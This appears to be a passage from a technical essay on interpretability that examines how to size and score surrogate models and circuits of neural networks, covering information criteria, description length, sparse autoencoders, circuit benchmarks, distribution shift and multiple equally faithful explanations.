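The method doesn't always find a small model. With 50 variables that each contributed a little, McLatchie and colleagues' procedure selected 30. A readout from a layer that spreads its information thinly over many units would probably be just as hard to reduce to a few units.

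### How close is close enough?

McLatchie and colleagues propose two rules for the last step, both based on a model's score, which is the estimated total log-probability it gives to held-out answers. One rule selects the smallest submodel whose score is within one standard error of the reference model's. The other selects the smallest submodel whose score is at most 4 nats below the reference model's. Both rules limit the loss in the total over all n answers, so the loss they allow per answer shrinks as n grows.

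The 4-nat rule allows a smaller loss per answer as n grows, from 0.004 nats at n = 1,000 to 0.000004 at a million. The standard-error rule behaves similarly when the answers come from the reference model itself, as they do for a network. A nearby submodel then loses n × KL nats on average, with a standard error of about √(2n × KL). The average loss is smaller than the standard error only when n × KL is below 2, so this rule allows a total loss of about 2 nats at any n.

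The next table applies some of these rules to the earlier illustration, in which the k-th unit added to a readout lowers its best divergence by 0.1/k² nats. The reference model is the readout from all 4,096 units. The tolerance figures exclude the error from estimating weights.

| Rule | Units at 1,000 inputs | Units at 1,000,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 14 | 447 |
| At most 4 nats lost in total | 25 | 3,520 |
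| At most 0.005 nats lost per input | 20 | 20 |
| At least 90% of the possible improvement | 6 | 6 |

The 4-nat rule selects an even larger readout than AIC does. With a million inputs, each unit that AIC leaves out would improve the fit by less than half a nat summed over all inputs, but together these units would improve it by about 199 nats. Piironen and colleagues expect projection to be most useful when data are scarce, and the usual tolerances suit that case. When the network is easy to query, only a tolerance fixed per input, or set as a share of the possible improvement, keeps the surrogate small.

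Statistics does not determine how large such a tolerance should be. Piironen and colleagues accept that a user may want to sacrifice more accuracy for a simpler model, and that this decision can be subjective. The usual reasons for wanting a small model also apply only partly to surrogates of a network. Using fewer body measurements saves work, but a researcher can read the values of every unit in a layer about as easily as those of three. Another possible reason is robustness to other inputs, which the next section discusses. The remaining reason is that a smaller model may be easier to understand.

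### Explaining one prediction

KL-LIME, which Peltola used to explain a single prediction, is a local form of projection. It replaces the weighted squared error in LIME, a 2016 method for fitting local surrogates, with KL divergence, so the same method works for class labels, counts and continuous outputs.

He chose the size of the explanation using relative explanatory power, which Dupuis and Robert introduced for projection in 2003. A surrogate's score is the fraction by which it reduces the divergence of a null model that ignores the input. Increasing the number of queries, n, makes the estimate of this fraction more precise but does not make a threshold of 0.8 stricter.

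Peltola gives an example of an 8 that the network misread as a 3. In the explanation, pixels on the left of the upper loop favoured "8", as expected, while parts of the right side favoured "3". To roughly measure uncertainty about the network's weights, he ran it 100 times with random units switched off and fitted a surrogate to each version. The surrogates differed most on the left side of the upper loop. A single fixed network would give only one set of outputs to fit, so this kind of uncertainty would disappear.

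A relative tolerance can be impossible to meet. The linear surrogates for that image levelled off at about 0.85, so a researcher who required 0.9 would have needed another kind of surrogate. The score also depends on how far the null model is from the network. A surrogate with a score of 0.85 is 0.3 nats from the network if the null model is 2 nats away, but 0.003 nats if the null model is 0.02 nats away. Reporting the divergence in nats along with the score avoids this ambiguity.

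### Short descriptions

The minimum description length (MDL) principle treats a model as a way of compressing data. Suppose a sender transmits n of the network's answers to someone who already has the prompts. In a two-part code, the sender first describes a surrogate, then encodes the answers using the surrogate's probabilities, with shorter codewords for likelier answers. A more accurate surrogate usually takes longer to describe but shortens the encoded answers. MDL selects the surrogate that minimizes the combined length of the two parts.

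In the first section's example, the best circuits with 10, 40 and 400 edges were 0.50, 0.06 and 0.05 nats from the network. If the network has 32,000 edges, specifying these circuits takes about 89, 305 and 2,146 nats, and each answer adds the circuit's divergence to the total. The 10-edge circuit gives the shortest code for up to about 490 answers, the 40-edge circuit for up to about 184,000, and the 400-edge circuit beyond that. The sender describes the circuit once, but its inaccuracy lengthens the code with every answer, so the circuit with the shortest code again gets larger as the number of answers grows.

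The sender needs to give each fitted weight only as precisely as n answers can determine it, which takes about ½ log n nats. This is BIC's penalty, and it too grows much more slowly with n than a real difference in fit does.

The length of a description also depends on what the receiver already has. Running a circuit requires the network's weights, and a receiver who has the weights could run the whole network instead. For that receiver, "keep every edge" is shorter than the description of any circuit, and it is perfectly accurate.

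In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov applied description length to probes that predict human labels from a network's activations. Earlier probes had sometimes predicted arbitrary labels about as accurately as real grammatical ones, so accuracy alone was weak evidence of what the activations encoded. Voita and Titov measured how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. In one version, the sender and the receiver train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next batch. Labels that a probe can learn from a few examples take fewer bits, and the real labels took fewer than the arbitrary ones. Description length is a better measure than accuracy of how easily a probe can extract a label, but neither shows whether the network uses the label.

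### Where short and sparse part ways

Description length has also been proposed as a replacement for sparsity in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE approximates a layer's activations by adding up a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature is a direction in the layer's activation space. Researchers usually train SAEs to reconstruct the activations while using as few features as possible on each token. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) argues that they should instead minimise description length while keeping reconstruction error within a chosen tolerance.

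If L features are active on a token, D is the size of the dictionary and each active feature's value takes B bits, describing the token's activations takes at most about

L × (B + log₂ D) bits.

Using fewer features per token lowers L but usually requires a larger dictionary, so each feature takes more bits to identify. An SAE for one layer of GPT-2 used 65 features per token from a dictionary of 25,000. At 7 bits per value, this takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 bits for sending the layer's 768 activations directly. The comparison is slightly biased in the SAE's favour because the SAE captured only 93% of the variance.

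The opposite extreme is a dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its description length as 13,993 bits per token, but their formula gives about 2,006, made up of 7 bits for the value and 1,999 for identifying the entry. This is still more than for the ordinary SAE, but by a much smaller margin. The formula leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary, which they treat as negligible for large data sets. This is reasonable for the ordinary SAE, whose dictionary takes about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number, because the shorter code saves that many bits after about 39,000 tokens. The extreme dictionary would have more than 10⁶⁰⁰ entries, which is too many to send.

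Every new token adds the same length to the description of the activations, but not to the description of the circuit. The preference for short codes therefore does not weaken as the data grow, provided the tolerance stays fixed.

Sparsity and description length also lead to different choices about when to split a feature. Suppose two features, A and B, are each present on 10% of tokens. An SAE can represent them with two features, or with three, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average, because it uses one feature instead of two when A and B occur together.

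| | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|
| Active features per token, A and B independent | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Bits per token, A and B independent | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Active features per token, A and B together on 8% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Bits per token, A and B together on 8% of tokens | 0.94 | 0.69 |

When A and B are independent, description length favours the two original features, while sparsity favours adding a third that carries no new information. When A and B usually occur together, both measures favour adding the third feature.

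Hierarchies give a similar result. Sparsity favours separate features for "bird" and "other animal", since at most one of them is active at a time. But it takes fewer bits to send whether "animal" is active and then, only if it is, whether the animal is a bird.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different widths to the same reconstruction error and compared their description lengths. The sparsest SAEs had features that looked like whole digits from the data set, and the densest had small, point-like features. The SAE with the shortest description had intermediate sparsity, and its features looked like pen strokes that could appear in several digits. Strokes are a sensible way to describe handwriting, so the result supports their argument. However, it comes from one simple data set, and the researchers inspected the features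 themselves rather than testing whether other people found the stroke features easier to understand.

A short code can also be useless as an explanation. A receiver who has GPT-2 can compute every activation from the text, and sending the text takes at most 15.6 bits per token. Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude such codes by requiring independent additivity, which means a reader can understand each feature separately and add the explanations together. This requirement is about what the reader can do with the description, and it does not follow from the description's length.

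### What a person can follow

People can hold only a few items in working memory at a time. This limit does not depend on n, so it remains a reason to prefer small surrogates as n grows. It does not set a precise limit on surrogate size, because people can study a long explanation in pieces and write things down.

Whether they can do so depends on how the parts fit together. With 65 active features that add up, a reader has 65 things to understand. If any two of them can interact, the reader also has 2,080 pairs to check. A linear readout adds up its units' contributions, so a readout with 40 units may be easier to follow than a circuit with 40 edges, where one component can change what another does. Peltola notes that even his most complex image explanations were often easy to read, because people are good at seeing patterns in images. He expects the number of parts to matter more for text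 or medical measurements.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, treat simplicity as one of several virtues of a good explanation, which they draw from the philosophy of science. Others include accuracy on known data, success on new data, and unification, the ability to explain several observations together. The paper distinguishes three kinds of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation refers to, conciseness is its description length, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that could generate it. An SAE's sparsity is a kind of parsimony, so the conflict over splitting features is between parsimony and conciseness.

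They also adapt the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. In their definition, an explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit would increase

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k is a measure of complexity. AIC divided by −2 has the same form, with k equal to the number of fitted parameters. AIC's penalty comes from a calculation of overfitting, however, whereas here the researcher chooses the complexity measure and its scale. The first term also grows with the amount of data while k(E) stays the same, so with enough queries an edit that adds another small detail will usually raise the score.

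Ayonrinde and Jaburi define virtues as reliable signs of truth, but simplicity is harder to defend as such a sign when the object is a trained network. Training rewards a network for its outputs, and usually not for having a mechanism that is short to describe. In Olah's toy model, the pressure towards sparsity produced a unit that the network did not have. A person may need a simple explanation to understand anything at all, but that does not make the explanation more likely to be true.

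The framework also doesn't say how to weigh one virtue against another. If one circuit is more accurate and another simpler, Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest looking for the best available trade-offs, which still leaves a choice among them. They acknowledge that it isn't always clear what counts as one entity, and that how to measure simplicity is still an open question. Using their own judgement under a rubric, they rate circuit research well on accuracy and falsifiability but poorly on unification, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and seldom ask how circuits for related tasks share parts.

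Compact proofs give simplicity a practical use. A researcher turns an explanation of the network into a proof that its accuracy is at least some value, and measures simplicity by how much computation the proof requires. Checking every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A good explanation lets the proof skip some of that computation, but if the explanation is poor, the proof may only guarantee an accuracy well below the true one. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees this way for networks much larger than those it has worked on.

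### Scoring circuits at every size

No criterion gives the right size for a circuit, so some researchers avoid choosing a size. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) scores a search method on a series of circuits that the method finds, with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the network's edges, and on the full network.

For each circuit, the benchmark computes a faithfulness ratio f from the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to an altered prompt. The ratio is 0 if the circuit does no better than a network with everything ablated and 1 if its logit difference equals the full network's. Plotting f against the share of edges gives a curve, which the benchmark summarises in two numbers:

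- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Lower is better.

The competition that Nikankin and colleagues entered used these two scores, and CMD is closer to output fidelity. The table gives CMD scores from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). EAP-IG is a variant of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps. The hybrid entry averages edge scores from four search methods.

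| Method | GPT-2 Small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| EAP, counterfactual ablation | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Hybrid | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Every method in the table is far better than chance, but none is best in every case. Another entry, which scores whole paths through the network, did well on IOI in GPT-2 Small (0.02) but much worse on the same task in Qwen-2.5 (0.57). Counterfactual ablation does better than mean ablation partly because the benchmark also uses counterfactual ablation to test the circuits.

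Small differences may be noise, especially in the multiple-choice task, whose private test set has only 50 questions. For the same method and network on that task, Mueller and colleagues reported a CMD of 0.18, and Arad and colleagues reported 0.09.

The two scores can also come from different circuits. The hybrid entry has a CPR of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 Small, so on average its circuits have a logit difference well over twice the network's. The area between a curve with that average and the line f = 1 must be at least 1.43, yet the same entry has a CMD of 0.03. A single series of circuits cannot have both scores, so the method must have produced one series for performance and another for matching the network.

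CMD depends very little on the circuits small enough to read. The area is measured over the share of edges, so circuits with less than 1% of the edges account for about 1% of the range, while those with between 50% and 100% account for half of it. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing with up to 2% of the edges and match the network perfectly from 5% upwards. Its CMD would be 0.034, about as good as most of the scores in the table for GPT-2 Small. In that network, 2% is about 650 edges and 5% about 1,625, so the method would score well without producing any useful circuit small enough to read. Random circuits score about 0.75 for the same reason, since a method that recovers nothing until it includes the whole network would score 0.749.

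The benchmark also counts a component as all its outgoing edges, so circuits made of whole components look large. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, Mueller and colleagues' two methods for scoring whole components had CMDs of 0.36 and 0.24. A reader might still find ten attention heads easier to follow than several hundred edges.

The curve itself is more useful than its area. With size on a logarithmic scale, it would show how much fidelity each tenfold increase in edges adds, and readers could apply their own tolerance. Plotting KL divergence would also be better than plotting the logit difference, because a circuit can reproduce the gap between two answers exactly while giving most of its probability to a third.

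## Does the closest surrogate stay closest on other kinds of input?

A small surrogate might still be preferable if, as McLatchie and colleagues suggest, it stayed closer to the network than a large one on unfamiliar inputs. But every divergence discussed so far is an average over one input distribution, D. If D changes, the best parameters of a wrong surrogate usually change too, and the ranking of the candidates can change.

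### Why the best parameters depend on D

If a family contains the network, some parameter value matches the network's output probabilities on every input. That value minimises the divergence at each input, so it also minimises any weighted average of the divergences. The choice of D then doesn't affect which parameters fit best, as long as its inputs are varied enough to determine them. In a family that doesn't contain the network, parameters that fit some inputs well usually fit others badly, so the parameters with the lowest average divergence depend on how often each kind of input appears in D.

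Buja and colleagues show that the best parameters are the same under every input distribution if and only if some parameter value makes the average gradient zero at each input. The part of K that comes from drawing inputs disappears under the same condition. With full output distributions, K has no other part, so a TIC penalty above zero is a sign that the surrogate's best parameters depend on D.

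### A reversal

Suppose a network answers "yes" or "no" using two internal features, a and b. Each is on for half of the inputs, independently of the other and of whether the input is computer code or ordinary prose. On code, the network answers "yes" with probability 0.9 when a is on and 0.1 when a is off, and it ignores b. On prose, it uses b in the same way and ignores a. A researcher fits surrogates to a mix that is 80% code.

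The best readout from a alone gives "yes" a probability of 0.82 when a is on and 0.18 when it is off. The best readout from b alone gives 0.58 when b is on and 0.42 when it is off. The table shows each surrogate's distance from the network in nats.

| Surrogate | Fitted and tested on 80% code | Same surrogate tested on 20% code | Refitted to 20% code |
|---|---|---|---|
| a only | 0.146 | 0.510 | 0.355 |
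| b only | 0.355 | 0.278 | 0.146 |
| a and b | 0.124 | 0.375 | 0.124 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

The best readout from a is closer to the network than the best readout from b when code makes up more than half of the inputs, and further away when it makes up less. If it isn't refitted, the readout from a does worse on the second mix than a surrogate that ignores the input. Adding b doesn't solve this, because the two-feature readout is the closest on the first mix but is further from the network than the readout from b on the second. A surrogate with separate weights for code and prose would match the network on any mix.

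No penalty computed on the first mix reveals the reversal. With 10,000 sampled answers, the readout from a leads the readout from b by about 2,090 nats, and the correct penalty for each is 2 nats. Using full output distributions instead of sampled answers lowers the penalties to about 0.8 and 1.3 nats. Because these are above zero, the researcher can infer that both readouts depend on D, but not that changing D would reverse their order. Held-out queries from the same mix would also favour a, and adding more of them would only increase the researcher's confidence in a.

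Refitting the surrogate to different parts of the sample is more informative. Buja and colleagues give more weight to one part of the input range at a time and check whether a coefficient changes. In data on homelessness in Los Angeles, the coefficient for the share of minority residents was negative where that share was low and positive where it was high. In the example above, the weight on a would be 4.4 in code and 0 in prose, compared with 3.0 on the mix. But this works only if the researcher thinks to separate code from prose and the sample contains both.

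### Weighting the sample

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each answer to a given input does not. For a fixed network that probability stays exactly the same, though it seldom does in real data.

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) introduced the standard remedy, which weights each answer's log-probability by w(x), the frequency of input x in the intended use divided by its frequency in the sample. Shimodaira showed that these weights minimise the expected KL loss when the model is wrong and the sample is large. When the model is correct, equal weights are best because unequal ones only add noise. With moderate samples, the best weights lie somewhere in between, and he selects them with a variant of the information criterion.

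The weights change the penalty to tr(J⁻¹K), where J is averaged over the intended inputs and K is now the average, over the sampled inputs, of w² times the squared gradient. In the example, reweighting the first sample to match a mix with 20% code gives each code answer a weight of 0.25 and each prose answer a weight of 4. The correct penalties are then about 6.8 nats for the readout from a and 4.4 for the readout from b, while AIC would still subtract 2. The weighted criterion selects b, but only because the researcher has specified the new mix.

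Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that for a correct family no method improves on ordinary unweighted fitting by more than a constant factor. They argue that this case is increasingly relevant because large modern models are nearly correct. That argument doesn't apply to sparse surrogates, which researchers keep small on purpose. For wrong families, Ge, Tang and colleagues use the same trace to bound the weighted estimate's extra loss, provided the weights are bounded.

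Iba and Yano (2021), in *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Weighted Inference*, extend WAIC to weighted fitting. They raise the weights to a power λ, where 0 gives ordinary fitting and 1 gives Shimodaira's full weights. In one test, they fitted a straight line to 50 noisy points from a symmetric curve that peaks at zero. The training inputs were centred on zero, where the best line is flat. The test inputs were centred on 0.5, mostly to the right of the peak, where the best line slopes downwards. As λ changed, the new criterion stayed close to the loss on the test inputs, but unweighted WAIC did not.

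Someone studying a network can often avoid weighting by running the network on the intended inputs and fitting the surrogate to the results. Weighting is mainly useful when new outputs are hard to obtain or only an old set is available. It can't help if the sample contains no prose, and it helps little if prose is very rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is prose and half the intended inputs are prose, each prose answer needs a weight of 5,000. A sample of 10,000 prompts is worth only about four drawn from the intended mix.

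### Simplified Transformers on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether simplified versions of a network still match it on new kinds of input. They trained small two-layer Transformers on 200,000 strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the network must find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. An attention head in the second layer does this by comparing vectors called queries and keys. The networks were almost perfect on strings with new bracket structures, and about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

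The researchers simplified this head in three ways and left the rest of the network unchanged. The first method projects the head's queries and keys onto the few directions in which they varied most across 1,000 training strings. The second replaces each query and key with the nearest of a small set of cluster centres. The third, one-hot attention, uses no data and puts all of the head's attention on the highest-scoring position.

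A projection from 32 dimensions to four gave the same predictions as the network nearly 100% of the time on strings with familiar structures. On new structures it often disagreed with the network, which was almost always right. On deeper strings, an eight-dimensional projection failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 where the network succeeded. Clustering produced similar gaps, so both methods understated how well the network generalises. One-hot attention matched the network everywhere except on deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate and so overstated the network's ability.

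The projections and clusters captured whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but captured the exact depth only roughly. The simplified head's attention therefore tended to fall on a bracket an even number of positions away from the correct one. Short strings contain fewer wrong brackets, which may be why the simplified versions did so well on them.

The strings with familiar structures were not typical of the training data, since none had more than 30 symbols. When Friedman and colleagues drew new strings at random from the training distribution, almost all had new structures, and the results were nearly identical to those for long strings with new structures. An ordinary random test sample would have revealed that gap, though not the one on deeper strings. The projections also keep the directions with the most variation, which may not be the ones that minimise KL divergence. The experiment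 is stronger evidence against unrepresentative test sets than against choosing surrogates by KL divergence.

For the second task, the researchers trained four-layer networks on Java functions to predict the next character, then simplified one attention head at a time by projection. The simplified networks agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. That head appears to help copy earlier text. The gaps were smaller for spaces and keywords, and the researchers found no gap on Java functions with deeper nesting.

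They also used SCAN, a task that translates short instructions into sequences of commands. The simplified network was no less faithful when a verb that the original network had seen only on its own appeared in new combinations, and only slightly less faithful on longer sequences. Unfamiliar inputs do not always make a simplified network less faithful, so researchers have to test each kind of change separately.

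### Refitting, and looking inside

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, found similar problems with SAEs and transcoders. They attribute these to a change in the main directions of the network's activations. Their remedy uses about 2,000 activation vectors from the new inputs to recalculate the direction each feature adds to the output, without changing the feature's activations. The table shows how much the network's log-loss changed when a transcoder replaced part of the network, where zero is ideal.

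| New inputs | GPT-2 Small, original | GPT-2 Small, refitted | Pythia-1.4B, original | Pythia-1.4B, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer web text | 0.0281 | 0.0167 | 0.0278 | 0.0269 |
| Financial filings | 0.0201 | 0.0009 | 0.0300 | 0.0230 |
| Prompts that induce false answers | 0.0473 | 0.0014 | 0.0354 | 0.0276 |

Refitting took less than three seconds. It helped much less in the larger network, and for an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B the change in log-loss fell only from 0.0652 to 0.0602. Training a new transcoder on 100 million tokens took about 39 minutes for GPT-2 Small and four hours for Pythia, and did not always help. On the prompts that induce false answers, GPT-2 Small's retrained transcoder changed the log-loss by 0.276.

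Refitting can also change the explanation of a prediction. For one prompt where GPT-2 predicts "American", Lim and colleagues compared the same three features before and after refitting. The features were equally active both times, but their combined contribution to nationality words, relative to other words, was −0.55 with the original directions and +1.39 with the new ones. This is a single example, but it shows that how a feature is interpreted can depend on the inputs used to fit it.

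Evidence from inside a network can sometimes predict its behaviour on new inputs when its outputs on familiar inputs can't. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers to classify bracket strings. Two rules fitted the training data equally well: the string has as many opening as closing brackets, or the brackets are properly nested. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they followed different rules on strings where the two rules disagreed. A surrogate based on either rule would match these networks about equally well on the training distribution, so comparing outputs there could not show which surrogate to choose.

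The researchers looked for attention heads that tracked nesting errors in familiar strings. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings too, but ablation showed that some of these heads had been working against the rule. The effect of ablating a head on familiar strings also correlated only weakly with the effect on unfamiliar ones. The heads helped predict which rule a network would follow, but a circuit chosen by ablation on familiar inputs might not describe how the network handles other inputs.

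*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) proposes identifying the mechanism a language model uses to solve a task on familiar inputs, then checking whether that mechanism is present on a new input to predict whether the model's answer will be correct. A researcher could use a similar check to see which inputs a surrogate still applies to.

### What average fidelity misses

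Even on familiar inputs, a surrogate can be close to the network on average and still lose something important. Eshbaugh, whose linear surrogates of regression networks came up in the first section, measures closeness with a linearity score. The score is the R² between the network's predictions and those of the best linear surrogate, which is the share of the variance in the network's predictions that a linear model can reproduce.

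On medical insurance cost data, the score was 0.92. The network's R² for the actual costs was 0.87, compared with 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the data and 0.67 for the surrogate. The surrogate therefore reproduced most of the network's behaviour but none of its advantage over a linear model. This is partly true by definition, because a linear surrogate can't fit the data better than the best linear model. The score can be high despite this loss, since the missing 8% can include everything useful that the network learned beyond a linear relationship.

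The surrogate's R² of 0.67 is surprisingly low. If the surrogate were the best linear fit to the network on the data used for scoring, adding a linear correction to the network would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to about 0.98. Such a large improvement is hard to believe, so part of the gap between the surrogate and the directly trained linear model probably comes from the method or data Eshbaugh used to fit the surrogate.

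For California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of the income distribution and also tested them on the two ends. The errors below are root mean squared errors against actual prices.

| Income group | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

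In the highest income group, the surrogate matched the network as well as it did in the middle group, but predicted prices better than the network did. In the lowest group, the score fell sharply. Some of that fall may occur because the score divides the surrogate's error by the variance of the network's predictions, which may be smaller within a narrow income group.

Average fidelity is a poor target for someone who wants to know why the network outperforms a simpler model, because a surrogate can score well by reproducing what the network and the simpler model have in common. That person could instead fit a surrogate to the difference between the two models' predictions.

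### Choosing inputs to match the use

One response to these problems is to choose D to match the intended use. A researcher who wants to explain how a network answers legal questions can run it on legal questions, and the surrogate closest to the network on those questions is the right one for predicting how the network answers them.

The drawback is that each use may need its own surrogate. In the example with code and prose, someone studying a coding assistant would report that the network follows a, while someone studying a chat service would report that it follows b. Each would be mostly right about their own inputs, but neither would discover that the network switches between the two. Similarly, Buja and colleagues suggest that studies combined in a meta-analysis can disagree because researchers fitted the same wrong model to different ranges of inputs. They also note that a wrong model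 looks more accurate over a narrow range, so a good fit on a narrow D is weak evidence about other inputs.

A broader D makes the surrogate less dependent on one use, but the surrogate is then less accurate for that use or has to be larger. A readout from a and b fitted to equal amounts of code and prose is 0.184 nats from the network on any mix, while the version fitted to 80% code was 0.124 nats away on its own mix. The broader readout's distance is the same on every mix because it gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 whenever a and b disagree, although the network's probability is always 0.9 or 0.1.

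Matching D to the use also requires knowing which inputs will occur. This is hardest when the explanation is meant to warn of unexpected behaviour. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting failures to generalise a significant challenge for current interpretability. A researcher can at least report the divergence separately for each known kind of input. For example, the readout from a is on average 0.146 nats from the network on the first mix, but 0.025 nats on code and 0.632 nats on prose.

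## Do surrogates with the same outputs describe the same mechanism?

Measuring the divergence on each kind of input shows where a surrogate's outputs are wrong, but not whether a surrogate with the right outputs computes them the same way the network does. Suppose a network copies its input, which is either on or off, into two internal units, A and B. It answers "yes" with probability 0.9 if at least one unit is on and 0.1 if both are off. A circuit that keeps only A has zero divergence from the network on every input, and so does one that keeps only B, yet each leaves out half of the mechanism, as ACDC's circuit did in the earlier OR-gate example.

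More data cannot separate the circuit from A and the circuit from B, because they always give the same probabilities and so have equal log-likelihoods in every sample. The log-likelihoods of the earlier readouts from u and v, by contrast, grew further apart. A penalty makes the choice worse, because any positive penalty per unit rules out the circuit with both A and B, which is the only correct description.

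The example adapts one in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which calls an explanation task identifiable if exactly one admissible surrogate has the lowest risk, apart from harmless symmetries. A task is non-identifiable if several incompatible surrogates tie for the lowest risk. Sometimes they tie because the family of surrogates is so flexible that many members fit, and a narrower family helps. In the network with A and B, they tie because the network itself has two pathways that are each sufficient. A preference for small circuits can't break this tie because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats the two units alike gives both circuits the same score.

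### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted such ties in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They ran each subgraph as a standalone network and kept those that got every answer right. For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to interpret every unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They found 85 circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 interpretations in total.

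They also worked in the other direction, starting from a logical formula for XOR and searching for units that behave like its intermediate steps. For two formulas, they found 159 placements in the network that passed every intervention test (explained below).

Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers increased from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation. The true numbers are higher, because the experiments covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline stopped at about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid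 circuits.

Méloux and colleagues judged circuits only by accuracy, so a KL criterion would break some of these ties. But it can't help us choose between interpretations of a single circuit, because labelling a unit "AND" or "OR" doesn't change any output.

The number of interpretations is also larger than the number of different explanations. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and some differ only in how a gate would respond to a combination of signals that never occurs. For example, one unit receives the signals "at least one input is off" and "both inputs are off". Two of the interpretations disagree only about how the unit would respond if the second were true and the first false, which is impossible. Merging all interpretations that differ only in this way leaves six.

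The remaining six differ in where they place the cut-off between a unit's "off" and "on" values. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 0.9 when both are on. A cut-off of 0.3 makes it an OR gate, and a cut-off of 0.7 makes it an AND gate.

### Small circuits in weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the network itself easier to explain. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They studied 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark.

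The circuit for each task is the smallest set of nodes found to reach a loss of 0.15 nats when all other nodes are mean-ablated, where a node is a single neuron or channel. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of 0.86 for the right answer. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary dense models with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

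The best evidence that a circuit described the network's steps came from a task about nested lists. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list should dilute the average and make the network close a nested list with too few brackets. The full network made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A different circuit with the same outputs on the original task might not have predicted this mistake.

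However, the search minimised a combination of task loss and circuit size, not the divergence from the network. Suppose the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.81. A circuit that gives it 0.99 has a task loss of 0.01 nats, compared with the network's 0.21, but its KL divergence from the network is 0.40 nats. The experiments therefore test the trade-off between size and loss more directly than they test a KL criterion.

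### Circuits that the network does not use

A 2026 replication trained small weight-sparse transformers on simple English stories. It confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than dense models, although the advantage was less consistent on one of three tasks. It then tested whether the circuits reflected what the network does.

Given a sentence with a male or female name, the network normally continues with "he" or "she", but one test in the replication used a nonsense task, searching for a circuit that continued with "is" after male names and "when" after female names. The search built a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, although the network itself does not behave this way. A similar loss on the real task took about 10 nodes.

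A KL criterion would have rejected this circuit. If the network gives "he" a probability of 0.9 and the circuit gives "is" at least 0.95, the circuit is at least 2.4 nats from the network. But the result shows how much freedom a search has when it can choose which nodes to ablate.

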